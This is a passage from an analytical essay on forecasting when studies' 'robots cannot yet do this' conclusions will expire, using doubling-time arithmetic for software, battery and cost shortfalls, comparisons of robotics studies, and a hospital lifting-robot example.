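If a study names the quantity that holds robots back, we can estimate when its "cannot now" conclusions will expire. Suppose performance has to improve F-fold to overturn a conclusion, and doubles every T. The number of doublings needed is log₂ F, so the conclusion lasts

T × log₂ F.

For a 16-fold shortfall, that is four doublings. At METR's original doubling time for software tasks, seven months, the conclusion lasts 28 months. At the recent 3.6 months, it lasts about 14, which is hardly longer than some journals take to publish a paper. Physical components can be much slower:

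| What has to improve | Shortfall | Rate of improvement | Conclusion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of software task | 16-fold | Doubles every 7 months | 28 months |
| Length of software task | 16-fold | Doubles every 3.6 months | 14 months |
| Battery energy per kilogram | 2-fold | 5% a year (assumed) | 14 years |
| Cost of a robot cleaner, welder or dishwasher, at best | 3.8-fold | Falls 3% a year | 44 years |

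Anthropic bases its forecast on the historical rate at which equipment has become cheaper, 3% a year. It expects robots to take 40 years to become competitive for 10% of job tasks. At 3% a year, prices would fall to about 30% of today's level in that time. If they fell by 10% a year, they would reach that level in 12 years, and if they fell by 20%, in five or six.

The 3% rate may be too slow. *How exposed is work to robotics?* notes that installing and programming a robot is a major barrier compared with the cost of the hardware, and that robots which generalise to new tasks could reduce that expense. But buyers would still have to pay for arms and motors. Choi reports that even a 20% price cut would raise the competitive share only to 0.8%.

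When a task needs several components, robots become practical for it only once the slowest component is ready. A home helper that needed all the improvements in the table would have good enough software in about 14 months, a good enough battery in 14 years and a low enough price in 44 years. For most of that time, demonstrations could look excellent while hardly anyone bought the robot.

However, whether a component is necessary depends on the design. If the helper can recharge during the day, it may not need a better battery. If four households share it, the cost to each immediately falls to a quarter. The conclusion holds only until some design can do the job, and a study of one design may overstate how long that will take.

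Mistakes about the size of the shortfall matter far more for components that improve slowly than for those that improve quickly. If a study puts F ten times too low, the job needs another 3.3 doublings. That adds a year for software whose performance doubles every 3.6 months, but 47 years for a battery that improves 5% a year. The rate of improvement may also change, as the record of trend forecasts shows.

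For many abilities, such as recognising that a soldier is trying to surrender, nobody has a scale for measuring F, so a base rate is better than nothing. Anthropic finds that over the past 50 years, robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work that they previously couldn't. At that pace, robots would be able to do 18% of the work they can't do today within ten years, and half of it within 34. The 2% is an average over decades in which most robots followed fixed programs, so progress may well be faster in the coming decade. Robots will also be able to do many of the new tasks only in settings built for them.

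### Why study the machines that exist

Most decisions about robots concern machines that someone can already buy or use. A care home choosing a lifting robot needs to know whether that particular model fits through its doors. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful when they develop or acquire it, and a lawyer can do that only once the weapon has been specified.

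Readers can also check a study of an existing design against the design itself, which they can't do with speculation about a future one. For example, Sharkey examined Arkin's proposed "ethical" control software, which represents guilt as a number that rises with each recorded violation and disables the weapon when it passes a limit. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat. A more serious criticism is that the software relied on other people to develop the systems that would tell a combatant from a civilian. The design confirms that it depends on these systems, although the systems themselves are missing and can't be inspected.

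The strongest objection to judging robots by current technology is that laws often outlast the machines that prompted them. A study of current robots is unreliable for any decision that will remain in force after its findings are out of date. If the findings should hold for ten years, a care home that will replace its robot in five can safely rely on them, but a treaty meant to last for generations needs either a procedure for review or reasons that don't depend on current technology, such as accountability or respect.

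### What a reliable study states

Readers can judge how long to trust a study if it gives the date of its evidence, the component that limits the robot, the threshold the robot must reach, and the result that would make its conclusions outdated. The studies above differ widely in how much of this they provide.

| Study | Limiting component | Threshold | Condition for revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey, 2012 | Sensors, definitions, common sense | As good as human soldiers, with no number | An unspecified surprise |
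| Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006 | Dexterity, navigation, safety | Described in words | None for the technical claims |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Mainly cost | Cheaper than a worker | Follows from the price trend |
| *How exposed is work to robotics?*, October 2026 | None | None | Not needed for a ranking that ignores feasibility |
| Rivière and Denain, February 2026 | Transfer to new objects and places | Stated for many tasks | Moving up one of five levels |

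Rivière and Denain come closest to the ideal. For furniture assembly, their robot must build a piece that it hasn't trained on, take no more than four times as long as an average person, and produce something sturdy enough for normal use. They rate this as "early research stage", because the best robot they found only positioned planks while a person did the screwing. These criteria make clear what kind of demonstration would change the rating. By contrast, the engineer Mary Cummings said in the article on Innovation Toronto that a drone able to pick a known person out of a crowd was a "long, long, long, long time" away, which is too vague to show when the forecast has failed.

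For example, suppose a hospital tests a lifting robot in December 2026 and finds that it needs rescuing in one lift out of ten, mostly because it can't feel a patient's weight shift. The hospital will accept one rescue in 1,000, so failures have to fall 100-fold, which is about 6.6 halvings. If failures halve every year, the verdict that the robot is too unreliable will hold for between six and seven years. The hospital could decide to repeat its tests when a manufacturer reports one failure in 100, the halfway point in halvings. Even if progress were twice as fast as expected, the hospital would then have about 20 months before a robot met its standard.

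The hospital should record separately any objection that doesn't depend on the failure rate, such as patients' wish for a person to lift them. Otherwise, when the robot passes its test, someone may assume that this objection no longer applies either.
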